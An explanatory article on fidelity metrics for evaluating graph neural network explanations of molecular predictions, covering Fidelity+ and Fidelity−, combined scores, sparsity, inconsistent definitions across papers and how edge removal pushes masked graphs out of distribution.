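# Fidelity metrics for graph neural network explanations and the out-of-distribution problem of masked graphs

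## Explaining a molecular prediction: models, masks and two kinds of correctness

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Researchers train GNNs to predict whether a compound will cause mutations in bacteria, pass from the blood into the brain or block a particular enzyme. The model returns only a probability, but a chemist who wants to redesign a toxic compound also needs to know which atoms and bonds drove the prediction.

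Explainers try to identify the part of a molecule responsible for a model's prediction. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a 2020 survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues, describes sixteen explainers for single predictions, and they often disagree. Fidelity metrics evaluate an explanation by deleting either the marked part of the molecule or everything else, running the model again, and measuring how much the prediction changes. These metrics are popular partly because they require no chemical knowledge. However, a molecule with a piece removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and a model's output on unfamiliar input can be close to arbitrary. The score may then reflect how unusual the input is more than how good the explanation is. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution (OOD) problem.

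### Message passing

A GNN first gives every atom a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the atom's element and perhaps other properties. It then updates the vectors in several rounds, called layers. In each layer, every atom receives a message from each atom it is bonded to, and the layer combines those messages with the atom's own vector. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) showed in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme.

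A single equation covers the models that matter here. It is a slightly simplified form of the one that Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) use in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*:

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \sum_{u \in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}, h_v^{(l)}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of atom $v$ at layer $l$, and $N(v)$ is the set of atoms bonded to $v$. The function $\psi$ produces the message from neighbour $u$, the coefficient $c_{uv}$ weights that message, and $\phi$ combines the old vector with the summed messages to give the new vector. Training sets the parameters of these functions. After $k$ layers, an atom's vector depends on everything within $k$ bonds of it. A readout then pools the atom vectors into one vector for the molecule, often by summing them, and a classifier turns that vector into a probability.

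Three architectures recur in the fidelity literature, and for present purposes they differ mainly in $c_{uv}$.

*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which sets every coefficient to 1 and adds the messages. A sum preserves how many neighbours of each kind an atom has. An average would lose this count, since one oxygen neighbour and two identical ones have the same mean.

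*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduces the Graph Convolutional Network (GCN). A GCN weights the message between bonded atoms $u$ and $v$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$, where $\tilde d$ is the node degree (the number of bonds at an atom) plus one. Between an atom with three bonds and an atom with one, the weight is $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2} \approx 0.35$.

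*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Graph Attention Network (GAT), which learns its coefficients. A small function scores each neighbour, and a softmax rescales the scores at each atom to add up to 1. GATv2 is a later variant.

In a GCN or a GAT, the weight on a bond depends on which other bonds are present, but in a GIN it does not.

### From edge scores to a mask

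The explainers discussed here are post hoc, meaning that they score each edge or node of one input graph without changing the trained model's parameters. *GNNExplainer* (2019) gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights separately for each molecule, so that the weighted graph still yields the original prediction. PGExplainer, from *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), trains one small network over many graphs to predict which edges matter. Grad-CAM, borrowed from image recognition, uses the gradient of the prediction with respect to the final atom vectors. SubgraphX searches through subgraphs and returns the best one whole.

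A soft mask gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, while a hard mask either keeps or removes each edge. Yuan and colleagues warn that soft masks suffer from "introduced evidence", because a bond with weight 0.4 is a new kind of object and may add meaning or noise that the original molecule did not contain. Hard masks avoid this and show a chemist exactly which bonds the explanation includes.

Turning scores into a hard mask takes a cut-off. One can keep every edge above a threshold, or rank the edges and keep a fixed number from the top. The size of the result is usually expressed as sparsity, the fraction of the graph left out:

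$$\text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|m|}{|M|}$$

where $|m|$ is the number of edges in the explanation and $|M|$ the number in the whole graph. A molecule with 30 bonds at sparsity 0.8 has an explanation of 6 bonds. The edges kept are the explanation subgraph, and what remains when they go is the complement.

Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing explainers only at equal sparsity, because removing a larger explanation tends to disturb the prediction more. Even at equal sparsity, comparison is difficult because some explainers give nearly every edge a nonzero score and others only a handful. Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) point out in *GInX-Eval* that once the cut-off goes past a method's nonzero scores, the remaining edges are picked at random and the evaluation no longer tests the method. GNN software also usually stores a bond as two directed edges, one for each direction of message, and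 an explainer may score them separately, so an explanation can include only one of them. Adding the two scores and treating the bond as one unit fixes this, though Di Mauro and colleagues found that the choice changed some of their results.

Explainers differ widely in the survey's own benchmark. On BBBP, a set of compounds labelled by whether they cross into the brain, Yuan and colleagues had each method mark its explanation at sparsity 0.7, removed the marked part, and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. The fall was 0.45 for SubgraphX, 0.20 for Grad-CAM, 0.15 for PGExplainer and 0.11 for GNNExplainer. Marking parts at random gave 0.12. To conclude from this that GNNExplainer did no better than chance and that SubgraphX (which comes from some of the same researchers) did far better, we have to assume that the fall measures the importance of what was removed.

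Inspecting the pictures does not settle the matter either. *PAGE* (2024) compares explanations from five methods on three mutagenic molecules at the same sparsity, and the methods mark different bonds. In two of the three molecules, only the paper's own method marks both the complete carbon ring and its nitro group. Three molecules in a paper that promotes one of the methods are weak evidence about which method is best, but they show that the explanation a chemist sees depends on the choice of method.

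### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments on this subject draw on the same few collections.

| Dataset | Graphs | What the model predicts | Structure taken as the true reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | molecules | whether the compound causes mutations in the bacterium *Salmonella typhimurium* | nitro (NO₂) and amine (NH₂) groups, or carbon rings and nitro groups |
| Mutagenicity | a separate collection of molecules | the same kind of property | much the same groups |
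| Benzene | 12,000 molecules | whether the molecule contains a benzene ring | the ring |
| BBBP | about 2,000 compounds | whether the compound crosses the blood–brain barrier | none |
| BACE | molecules | whether the compound inhibits the enzyme β-secretase 1 | none |
| BA-2Motifs | synthetic graphs | which of two small motifs the graph contains | the motif |

BA-2Motifs is the one dataset here with the correct explanation built in. Each graph is a random Barabási–Albert (BA) graph with either a five-node "house" or a five-node cycle attached, and the attached shape determines the label. All nodes have identical features, so a model can only succeed by using the graph's structure. The house contains the cycle, so removing the edge shared by its triangular roof and square base turns a house graph into a cycle graph, which has the other label.

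Two papers that both report a score "on MUTAG" may not have used the same molecules. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) lists 4,337 molecules in MUTAG, while Amara and colleagues list 2,951. Di Mauro and colleagues treat MUTAG and Mutagenicity as separate datasets and trace them to chemistry papers from 1991 and 2005. The size of BA-2Motifs also varies, from 800 graphs in the paper that introduced it to 1,000 in Amara and colleagues' table.

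### Faithful and plausible explanations

We can use the last column of the table to check whether the explainer marked the true reason. This tests plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people believe to be the cause. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model itself uses. An explanation can have one property without the other, because the model may not use the cause that people have in mind.

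Suppose a GNN has learned to detect mutagens by a system of fused carbon rings that happens to be common among the mutagens in its training set, whereas a chemist would name the nitro group as the cause. An explainer that marks the rings is faithful to the model but implausible to the chemist. Marking the nitro group would be plausible but unfaithful, and would mislead the chemist into thinking the model had learned the right chemistry. Anyone who wants to catch a model relying on the wrong feature therefore needs faithfulness first. Yuan and colleagues likewise hold that explanations should identify the features that are important "for the model, not our humans".

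The example is close to the real situation with mutagens. Yuan and colleagues name carbon rings and nitro groups as the known causes, while the annotation that Amara and colleagues use, which comes from the PGExplainer paper, covers nitro and amine groups. An explainer that marks the rings would therefore be right by the first account and wrong by the second. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the second list as an assumption of PGExplainer, which trains only on mutagens that contain at least one of the two groups. Some mutagens, including one of the three molecules in *PAGE*, contain no recognised group, so there is nothing to score an explanation's plausibility against.

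Even when a planted motif determines the label, a model may not have learned to use it. Amara and colleagues trained a GIN and a GAT on BA-2Motifs. The GIN reached 98.8% accuracy on test graphs and the GAT 42.8%, no better than guessing between two classes, so they left the GAT out of their explanation experiments on that dataset. If they had kept it, an explainer that always marked the house or the cycle would have earned a perfect plausibility score, even though the GAT had evidently not learned to use either motif. It is much safer to infer that the GIN uses the motifs, because it is hard to see how a model could be right 98.8% of the time without using them or something tied to them.

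Researchers can check plausibility against a reference explanation, though the reference may be disputed. They have no such reference for faithfulness, because nobody knows independently what the model uses. This makes it appealing to test the model directly by changing the input and observing the output.

### Why training leaves some outputs open

A training distribution describes which kinds of molecule occur, and how often, in the population that the training examples come from. Training adjusts the model's parameters until most of its predictions on the examples are right. If training goes well, the model also predicts well on new molecules from the same population, which a test set checks. Nothing in this procedure corrects or tests the model's output on inputs from outside that population.

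Suppose a training set contains molecules with a carbon ring and a nitro group, molecules with only the ring, and molecules with neither. Only those with both are mutagenic. Two rules fit these data perfectly.

| Ring | Nitro group | In the training set? | Rule A: "has a nitro group" | Rule B: "has a nitro group and a ring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | mutagenic | mutagenic |
| yes | no | yes | safe | safe |
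| no | no | yes | safe | safe |
| no | yes | no | mutagenic | safe |

The rules differ only in the last row, and no training or test molecule falls there. Suppose an explainer marks the nitro group, and an evaluator keeps that group and deletes the rest. The resulting graph falls in the last row, so the explanation looks perfect under rule A and worthless under rule B, even though the rules agree on every training and test molecule.

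The low score is correct for rule B, because rule B is written out in words and requires a ring. A trained network contains no such written rule. Its output for a lone nitro group is a by-product of parameters that were trained for other purposes, and training again from a different random start can change that output. The output also doesn't indicate whether the input is meaningful, because a two-class model always returns two probabilities that add up to 1, and a meaningless input can get 0.95 as easily as a familiar one.

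A chemically valid input can still be out of distribution. Molecules in the Benzene dataset have 20.6 atoms on average. If an explainer marks the benzene ring perfectly, the evaluator feeds the model only the ring's six atoms. Benzene is a real substance, but a model trained on molecules averaging about three times that size has had little or no training on anything so small.

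## Computing Fidelity+ and Fidelity−

Fidelity scores for GNNs started out as a drop in accuracy. Yuan and colleagues trace the idea to *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, 2019), which adapted several explainers from image recognition to graphs. The same group defined the score for molecules in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). An explainer gives every atom a score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator blanks out every atom scoring above 0.01. Fidelity is the resulting drop in the model's classification accuracy. If the explainer found the atoms the model relies on, accuracy should fall a lot.

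Yuan and colleagues pair Fidelity+, the change in the prediction after removing the explanation subgraph, with Fidelity−, the change after removing everything else. Fidelity+ tests whether the model needs the subgraph, and Fidelity− tests whether the subgraph is enough on its own. In *GraphFramEx* (2022), Amara, Ying and colleagues distinguished fidelity measured against the model's own prediction from fidelity measured against the true label, and proposed a way to combine Fidelity+ and Fidelity− into one score.

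### The probability version

Let $f(G)_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$ for a molecule $G$. Take $c$ to be the class that the model predicts for the whole molecule, $S$ the explanation subgraph and $G \setminus S$ the complement. Over $N$ molecules,

$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{c_i}\Big)$$

$$\text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f(G_i)_{c_i} - f(S_i)_{c_i}\Big)$$

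A higher Fidelity+ is better because a large fall means the model needed the marked part (necessity). A lower Fidelity− is better because a small fall means the marked part contains most of the information the model used (sufficiency). Both scores lie between −1 and 1.

A correct explanation can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose a model calls a molecule mutagenic if it has at least one nitro group, and a molecule has two. Keeping only one group preserves the prediction, so that group is sufficient and does well on Fidelity−. Removing it doesn't change the prediction, because the other group is still there, so it does badly on Fidelity+. *GraphFramEx* notes that, for this reason, one prediction can have several sufficient explanations.

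The model also receives very different inputs for the two scores. For a molecule with 30 bonds at sparsity 0.8, the evaluator removes the 6 bonds in the explanation to compute Fidelity+ and the other 24 to compute Fidelity−. So when explanations are small, the inputs for Fidelity− are usually much further from the model's training data.

### A worked example

This example uses invented probabilities. Nitrobenzene is a benzene ring with one nitro group attached. Without hydrogens, it has 9 bonds: 6 in the ring, 1 between the ring and the nitrogen (C–N), and 2 between the nitrogen and its oxygens (N–O). Suppose a GNN gives the following probabilities for the whole molecule and for versions with some bonds removed.

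| Graph given to the model | Bonds left | Probability of "mutagenic" |
|---|---|---|
| whole molecule | 9 | 0.90 |
| one ring bond, or the C–N bond, removed | 8 | 0.88 |
| one N–O bond removed | 8 | 0.80 |
| two ring bonds removed | 7 | 0.86 |
| both N–O bonds removed | 7 | 0.55 |
| only the two N–O bonds kept | 2 | 0.30 |
| only two ring bonds kept | 2 | 0.52 |

One explainer marks the two N–O bonds and another marks two ring bonds. Both explanations have sparsity 1 − 2/9 ≈ 0.78, so neither has an advantage in size.

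| Explanation | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− |
|---|---|---|
| two N–O bonds | 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| two ring bonds | 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04 | 0.90 − 0.52 = 0.38 |

The N–O bonds win easily on Fidelity+, but the ring bonds win on Fidelity−.

We should be suspicious of the Fidelity− result. On graphs close to the whole molecule, removing a ring or C–N bond lowers the output by 0.02, removing one N–O bond lowers it by 0.10, and removing both N–O bonds lowers it by 0.35. If this pattern held for smaller fragments, keeping only the N–O bonds would remove 7 ring and C–N bonds, for a Fidelity− of 7 × 0.02 = 0.14. Keeping only two ring bonds would remove 5 ring and C–N bonds and both N–O bonds, for a Fidelity− of 5 × 0.02 + 0.35 = 0.45. The N–O bonds would then have the better Fidelity+ and Fidelity−. They have the worse Fidelity− in the first calculation only because the model's outputs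 on two-bond fragments depart from the pattern.

As with the lone nitro group in the previous section, 0.60 is a fair score if the model really requires a ring, but it may only reflect an output that training left open. The ring pair's 0.52 is also close to a coin toss. If a model outputs about 0.5 for any fragment that resembles nothing in its training set, every meaningless fragment of nitrobenzene gets a Fidelity− of about 0.4, which is better than the nitro group's score here. (The outputs also depend on how the evaluator takes a bond out, and robust fidelity removes only a few bonds at a time to keep the model nearer to familiar graphs.)

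In the survey by Yuan and colleagues, the two scores sometimes rank an explainer very differently. On BA-2Motifs at sparsity 0.7, PGExplainer had the best Fidelity− of all the methods (0.02, against 0.54 for random marking), but its Fidelity+ was much worse than that of random marking (0.11 against 0.49). On BBBP, GNNExplainer beat random marking on Fidelity− (0.16 against 0.22) but not on Fidelity+. The BBBP result is not very surprising, because GNNExplainer tunes its mask to preserve the original prediction, which is close to what Fidelity− measures.

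SubgraphX has a similar advantage on Fidelity+. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a search for the subgraph with the highest Shapley value. The Shapley value is a weighted average of how much the prediction rises when the subgraph joins various subsets of the molecule's other atoms. When the subset contains all the other atoms, that rise is exactly the molecule's Fidelity+. SubgraphX therefore partly optimises the metric on which the survey ranks it first, so its wide lead is weaker evidence of a better method than it looks.

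### Counting changed predictions

The other common version ignores probabilities and looks only at the predicted class. Yuan and colleagues write it as

$$\text{Fidelity+}^{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus S} = y_i)\Big)$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class for the whole graph, $\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus S}$ is the predicted class for the complement, and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity− has the same form with $S$ in place of $G \setminus S$.

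The score's meaning depends on $y_i$. The survey describes $y_i$ as the "original prediction", so the first term is always 1 and the score is the share of graphs whose predicted class changes. If $y_i$ is the true label, the score is a drop in accuracy, as it was for Pope and colleagues.

*GraphFramEx* defines both versions and names them after what the user wants to explain. To explain the model, the evaluator compares with its original prediction:

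$$\text{fid}_+ = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus S} = \hat y_i)$$

To explain the phenomenon (in our case, the chemistry), the evaluator compares with the true label:

$$\text{fid}_+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big|\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i) - \mathbb{1}(\hat y_i^{\,G\setminus S} = y_i)\Big|$$

With two classes and the same masks, these two formulas give the same number. Both count 1 if the prediction changes, because it must go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and 0 if it stays the same. Most of the molecular datasets here have two classes, so the choice of formula doesn't affect their scores. With three or more classes, a change from one wrong class to another counts as 1 in the model version and 0 in the phenomenon version.

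The choice of label matters much more for the probability version. Suppose nitrobenzene's label in the dataset were "safe", so that the model's 0.90 for "mutagenic" is an error. Removing the N–O bonds raises the probability of the true label from 0.10 to 0.45, which gives a Fidelity+ of −0.35. Measured on the predicted class, the same explanation gets +0.35. Using the true label therefore gives a bad score to an explanation that correctly identifies the cause of an error. The predicted class is the right choice for measuring faithfulness, and both *FlowX* (2022) and *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) use it.

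Counting classes also loses information. Yuan and colleagues remark that the probability version is more sensitive, and for nitrobenzene the difference is large. With a threshold of 0.5, removing the N–O bonds leaves the prediction at "mutagenic" (0.55), so Fidelity+ is 0. Keeping only those bonds gives "safe" (0.30), so Fidelity− is 1. Both are the worst possible scores. The ring pair also gets 0 on Fidelity+, but it gets a perfect 0 on Fidelity− because keeping only the pair gives 0.52, just above the threshold.

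However, probabilities depend on a model's confidence, which varies between models for reasons unrelated to explanations. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, argue that scores computed from raw outputs are unreliable across models because decision boundaries and output scales differ. For example, doubling the nitrobenzene model's logits (the numbers that the softmax turns into probabilities) leaves every predicted class the same but changes the probabilities from 0.90 to 0.99, 0.55 to 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.16. The N–O explanation's Fidelity+ then rises from 0.35 to 0.39 and its Fidelity− from 0.60 to 0.83. The probability version is therefore suitable for comparing explainers on one fixed model, but much less so for comparing a GIN with a GAT.

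### What an average can hide

The probability scores are averages of signed numbers. If removing the explanation lowers the probability by 0.4 for one molecule and raises it by 0.4 for another, the average is 0, the same as if nothing had changed.

Negative values occur in practice. On Graph-Twitter, a set of tweets that Yuan and colleagues converted into graphs of words, SubgraphX had an average Fidelity− of −0.11. On average, the model was more confident when given only the words SubgraphX kept than when given the whole tweet. Since lower is better, −0.11 ranks as better than 0, the score of an explanation that preserves every prediction exactly. It is unclear why extra confidence on a fragment should count in an explanation's favour, especially if the fragment is out of distribution. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this problem, as does reporting the spread of the individual scores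 alongside the mean.

Averaging over classes causes another problem. A model may predict "safe" by default whenever it detects no toxic group. No part of a safe molecule is then necessary for the prediction, and almost any part is sufficient, so every explanation of a safe molecule, even a random one, gets a Fidelity+ and a Fidelity− near 0. If an explainer scores 0.8 on mutagens and 0 on safe compounds, its average over a balanced dataset is 0.4. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* reports fidelity only for compounds labeled "mutagenic".

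### Merging the scores into one number

A simple way to merge the scores is to subtract Fidelity− from Fidelity+, with higher values being better. In the probability version, the prediction for the whole molecule cancels out:

$$\big(f(G) - f(G\setminus S)\big) - \big(f(G) - f(S)\big) = f(S) - f(G \setminus S)$$

The difference therefore compares two cut-up graphs. The whole molecule, the only one of the three graphs we know to be like the training data, affects the difference only by determining which class to look at.

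*GraphFramEx* instead recommends the characterization score, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity+ and 1 − Fidelity−:

$$\text{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{fid}_-}}$$

With equal weights, this harmonic mean works like the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. It is close to 0 if either part is close to 0, so an explanation needs to be both necessary and sufficient to score well. The definition uses the class-counting scores, which lie between 0 and 1. Probability scores can be negative, and using them can make the harmonic mean exceed 1 or lose its meaning.

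Unfaithfulness, another single score, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give it as

$$U = 1 - \exp\big(-D_{KL}(P_{\text{orig}} \,\|\, P_{\text{expl}})\big)$$

and cite *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), which introduced the GraphXAI benchmark, as its source. Here $P_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's full list of class probabilities for the whole graph, and $P_{\text{expl}}$ is the list when the evaluator keeps only the highest-scoring part. $U$ runs from 0 (nothing changed) to 1, and lower is better. Like Fidelity−, it tests only sufficiency. Unlike the probability version of Fidelity−, it can't go below 0: if a fragment raises the probability of "mutagenic"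 from 0.90 to 0.99, Fidelity− is −0.09 but unfaithfulness is 0.13.

For the invented nitrobenzene model, these scores come out as follows.

| Score | Better | Two N–O bonds | Two ring bonds | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+ (probability) | higher | 0.35 | 0.04 | N–O |
| Fidelity− (probability) | lower | 0.60 | 0.38 | ring |
| Fidelity+ (class) | higher | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Fidelity− (class) | lower | 1 | 0 | ring |
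| Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− (probability) | higher | −0.25 | −0.34 | N–O |
| Characterization score (probability, equal weights) | higher | 0.37 | 0.08 | N–O |
| Unfaithfulness | lower | 0.55 | 0.29 | ring |

The choice of which row to report can determine which explainer ranks highest. Reporting Fidelity+ and Fidelity− separately is safer because readers can compute the combined scores from them but can't recover the two values from a combined score.

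### Explanation size

Suppose an explainer marks the whole molecule. The explanation subgraph is then the molecule itself, so Fidelity− is 0, a perfect score. The complement is an empty graph. If the model classifies an empty graph as safe, every mutagenic prediction flips, and the class version of Fidelity+ is a perfect 1. The characterization score is then also 1, even though a chemist learns nothing from the explanation.

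Less extreme versions of the same problem affect real comparisons. Pope and colleagues applied the same cut-off of 0.01 to every explainer, so each explainer could mark a different number of atoms. Contrastive gradient had the highest fidelity but low sparsity, while contrastive excitation backpropagation was the sparsest method but had low fidelity. We can't tell whether contrastive gradient found better atoms or just marked more of them. *FlowX* likewise reports that explanations with higher sparsity tend to have lower Fidelity+ and higher Fidelity−, so they look worse on both metrics.

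The usual remedy is to fix either the sparsity, as Yuan and colleagues advise, or the number of edges, as *GraphFramEx* does because a person can only take in so many edges, however big the graph is. Six bonds are 60% of a molecule with 10 bonds but 10% of a molecule with 60, so a fixed number favors explanations of small molecules. Some explainers, such as SubgraphX, don't rank edges, and an evaluator can then only compare explanations of roughly similar size.

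A single size can still mislead, so Yuan and colleagues plot Fidelity+ and Fidelity− across a range of sparsity levels. In the nitrobenzene example, suppose one explainer ranks the bonds N–O, N–O, C–N and another ranks them N–O, C–N, N–O. Their Fidelity+ scores at each size are:

| Bonds removed | N–O, N–O, C–N | N–O, C–N, N–O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

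The explainers tie at one bond and at three, but differ by 0.23 at two. This is because removing both N–O bonds lowers the model's output more than twice as much as removing one, so the second explainer scores low until its list includes the second N–O bond. Averaging such a curve gives a single number, but that number depends on the range of sizes. *GraphFramEx* also mentions the area under a curve of "Fid+/(1-Fid-)". If we read that as a ratio, it is flawed because a worse Fidelity− shrinks the denominator and so raises the ratio.

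Another approach is to multiply fidelity by sparsity, as *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) does when explaining models that detect rumours on social media. Marking the whole graph then gives 0, because its sparsity is 0. But the paper multiplies the average fidelity by the average sparsity instead of averaging the products for each graph. Suppose an explainer marks everything in half of the graphs (fidelity 1, sparsity 0) and nothing in the other half (fidelity 0, sparsity 1). Each explanation is useless and has a product of 0, yet the product of the averages is 0.25.

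### The same names for different scores

Papers use "fidelity" for different metrics. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* uses it for the fall in probability after removing the explanation, which is Fidelity+. *MotifExplainer* (2022) evidently uses it for Fidelity−, since its tables are marked "The less the better" and it aims for explanations that give a similar prediction to the original graph. A reader who assumed both papers used the same metric would rank one paper's explainers in reverse order.

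The plus and minus signs don't always help. Proszewska and Siddharth write of "fidelity+ (also called sufficiency)", although Fidelity+ measures necessity in the survey and in *GraphFramEx*. In the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, the text first describes Fidelity+ in the usual way, as the effect of removing important nodes. The formulas below it have the names the other way round:

| Source | Score | What the evaluator does | Better |
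|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues; *GraphFramEx* | Fidelity+ | removes the explanation | higher |
| Yuan and colleagues; *GraphFramEx* | Fidelity− | keeps only the explanation | lower |
| Zhang and colleagues (formulas) | Fidelity+ | keeps only the explanation | lower |
| Zhang and colleagues (formulas) | Fidelity− | removes the explanation | higher |

The appendix then gives the standard formula for the characterization score. With the swapped scores, this formula would give a perfect 1 to an explanation that is neither necessary nor sufficient, and 0 to one that is both. The paper's main results use a different metric, so the error has little effect on them, but anyone who copies the formulas into code will get wrong scores.

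Published definitions of sparsity also disagree. *MotifExplainer* defines it as the proportion of edges the explainer selects, which is one minus the usual definition. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* defines it in words as the fraction of edges outside the explanation, but its formula inverts the ratio to $1 - |E|/|S|$, where $E$ is the set of edges in the graph and $S$ is the set in the explanation. For 2 bonds out of 9, this gives −3.5 instead of 0.78. A useful check before using a published score is to compute it by hand for an explanation that marks the whole graph. Sparsity should be 0, and so should the score that keeps only the explanation.

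### What PyTorch Geometric computes

Many people call a library instead of writing the formulas themselves. PyTorch Geometric, a software library for GNNs, provides the function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, whose documentation (version 2.5.1) refers to *GraphFramEx* for the definitions. The function returns Fidelity+ and Fidelity−, in that order. For a model explanation, it compares predicted classes with the original prediction. For a phenomenon explanation, it compares them with the true label and takes absolute values. The documented formulas don't use probabilities.

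So for a single molecule, each score can only be 0 or 1. For the invented nitrobenzene model and the N–O explanation, Fidelity+ is 0, even though the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55, and Fidelity− is 1. To compute the probability version, the evaluator has to run the model on the whole molecule, the complement and the explanation subgraph, then subtract the probabilities. If a paper's only description of its fidelity calculation is that it used PyTorch Geometric, its scores probably measure class changes and are not comparable with the survey's benchmark, which uses probabilities.

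### Regression targets

Some models predict a quantity and not a class. A solubility model, for example, may output the base-10 logarithm of the concentration at which a compound stops dissolving. The formulas above need a predicted class, so they don't apply directly. A natural adaptation is to use the absolute change in the output:

$$\text{Fidelity+} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(G_i) - f(G_i\setminus S_i)\big| \qquad \text{Fidelity−} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big|$$

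Higher is still better for Fidelity+ and lower for Fidelity−. The absolute value is essential because an important group can raise or lower solubility. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that removing a hydroxyl group from one compound changes the output from −2.0 to −3.1, and removing a chlorine atom from another changes it from −3.0 to −2.1. The signed changes, 1.1 and −0.9, average to 0.1, which makes both groups look unimportant. The absolute changes average to 1.0, a tenfold difference in solubility. The signs are still worth reporting for individual molecules, because a chemist wants to know whether a group raises or lowers solubility.

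For regression, these scores are in the units of the target. Dividing them by the standard deviation of the model's predictions on the test set makes them comparable across datasets. A score of 0.5 then means that the output moved by half a standard deviation. Regression outputs are also unbounded, unlike probabilities, so one fragment with an extreme output can dominate the mean. The median is therefore a useful check.

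Fragment size also affects Fidelity−. If the readout sums the atom vectors and the evaluator deletes the atoms outside the explanation, a small fragment gives a much smaller sum than a whole molecule, so the predicted solubility may change a lot whichever atoms the evaluator keeps. Scoring random explanations of the same size shows roughly how large this change is, and an explainer's Fidelity− is impressive only if it is well below theirs.

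## Choosing what it means to remove an edge

The fidelity formulas compare a model's output on $G$ with its output on $G \setminus S$, but they don't specify how to remove $S$. The survey by Yuan and colleagues describes getting the new graph by "keeping features" of the original according to the complementary mask. *FlowX* sets the masked-out values to 0. Implementing either definition still requires deciding whether to delete the edge from the graph, and whether the model then recomputes the weights on the remaining edges. These decisions change the score in a GCN or a GAT.

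### Five kinds of removal

| Removal | What the model computes on | Question about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | a graph without the edge, with every coefficient recomputed | What would it predict if the bond did not exist? |
| Zero edge weight | the full graph, with a 0 wherever the layer uses the weight | Depends on the layer |
| Message suppression | the full graph and its original coefficients, with the edge's message set to zero | How much does the prediction depend on what passes along the bond? |
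| Zero node features | the full set of bonds, with some atoms blank | How much does the prediction depend on what these atoms are? |
| Soft mask | the full graph, with each message scaled by a weight | How does the prediction respond to weakening the messages by these amounts? |

With structural deletion, we must also decide whether to keep atoms that lose all their bonds. The "hard" selection of Amara and colleagues drops them, while Di Mauro and colleagues keep every atom. If we keep only the two N–O bonds of nitrobenzene, the first rule gives a graph of three atoms and the second gives one of nine, including six isolated carbons whose vectors still enter the readout. Deletion also does not change node features. Di Mauro and colleagues gave each node of Reddit-Binary, a social-network benchmark, its degree as a feature, so a node that loses all its edges still has its old degree as an input.

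Setting an edge's weight to zero does not always have the same effect as deleting the edge, because layers use the weight in different places. If a GCN computes its degrees from the weights, a zero-weight edge drops out of the degrees too, and the result is the same as deletion. In the GAT layers that Amara and colleagues describe, the weight only adds a term to the attention score, so a zero-weight edge keeps the part of its score that comes from the atoms. Their GINE layer (a GIN that also takes edge features) adds a transformed copy of the weight to the neighbour's vector, so the neighbour's vector still goes through when the weight is 0.

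SubgraphX removes nodes by setting their features to zero and keeps all the edges. Yuan and colleagues chose this because graphs are "very sensitive to structural changes". It avoids unfamiliar structures but introduces unfamiliar features. Every node in BA-2Motifs, for example, has a feature vector of ones, so a model trained on that dataset has never received a zero vector. A zeroed node can also still pass messages. In a GCN, it sends nothing useful in the first layer, but in the second it passes on what it received from its neighbours. Zeroing a node affects all its edges at once, so this method can't test a single edge.

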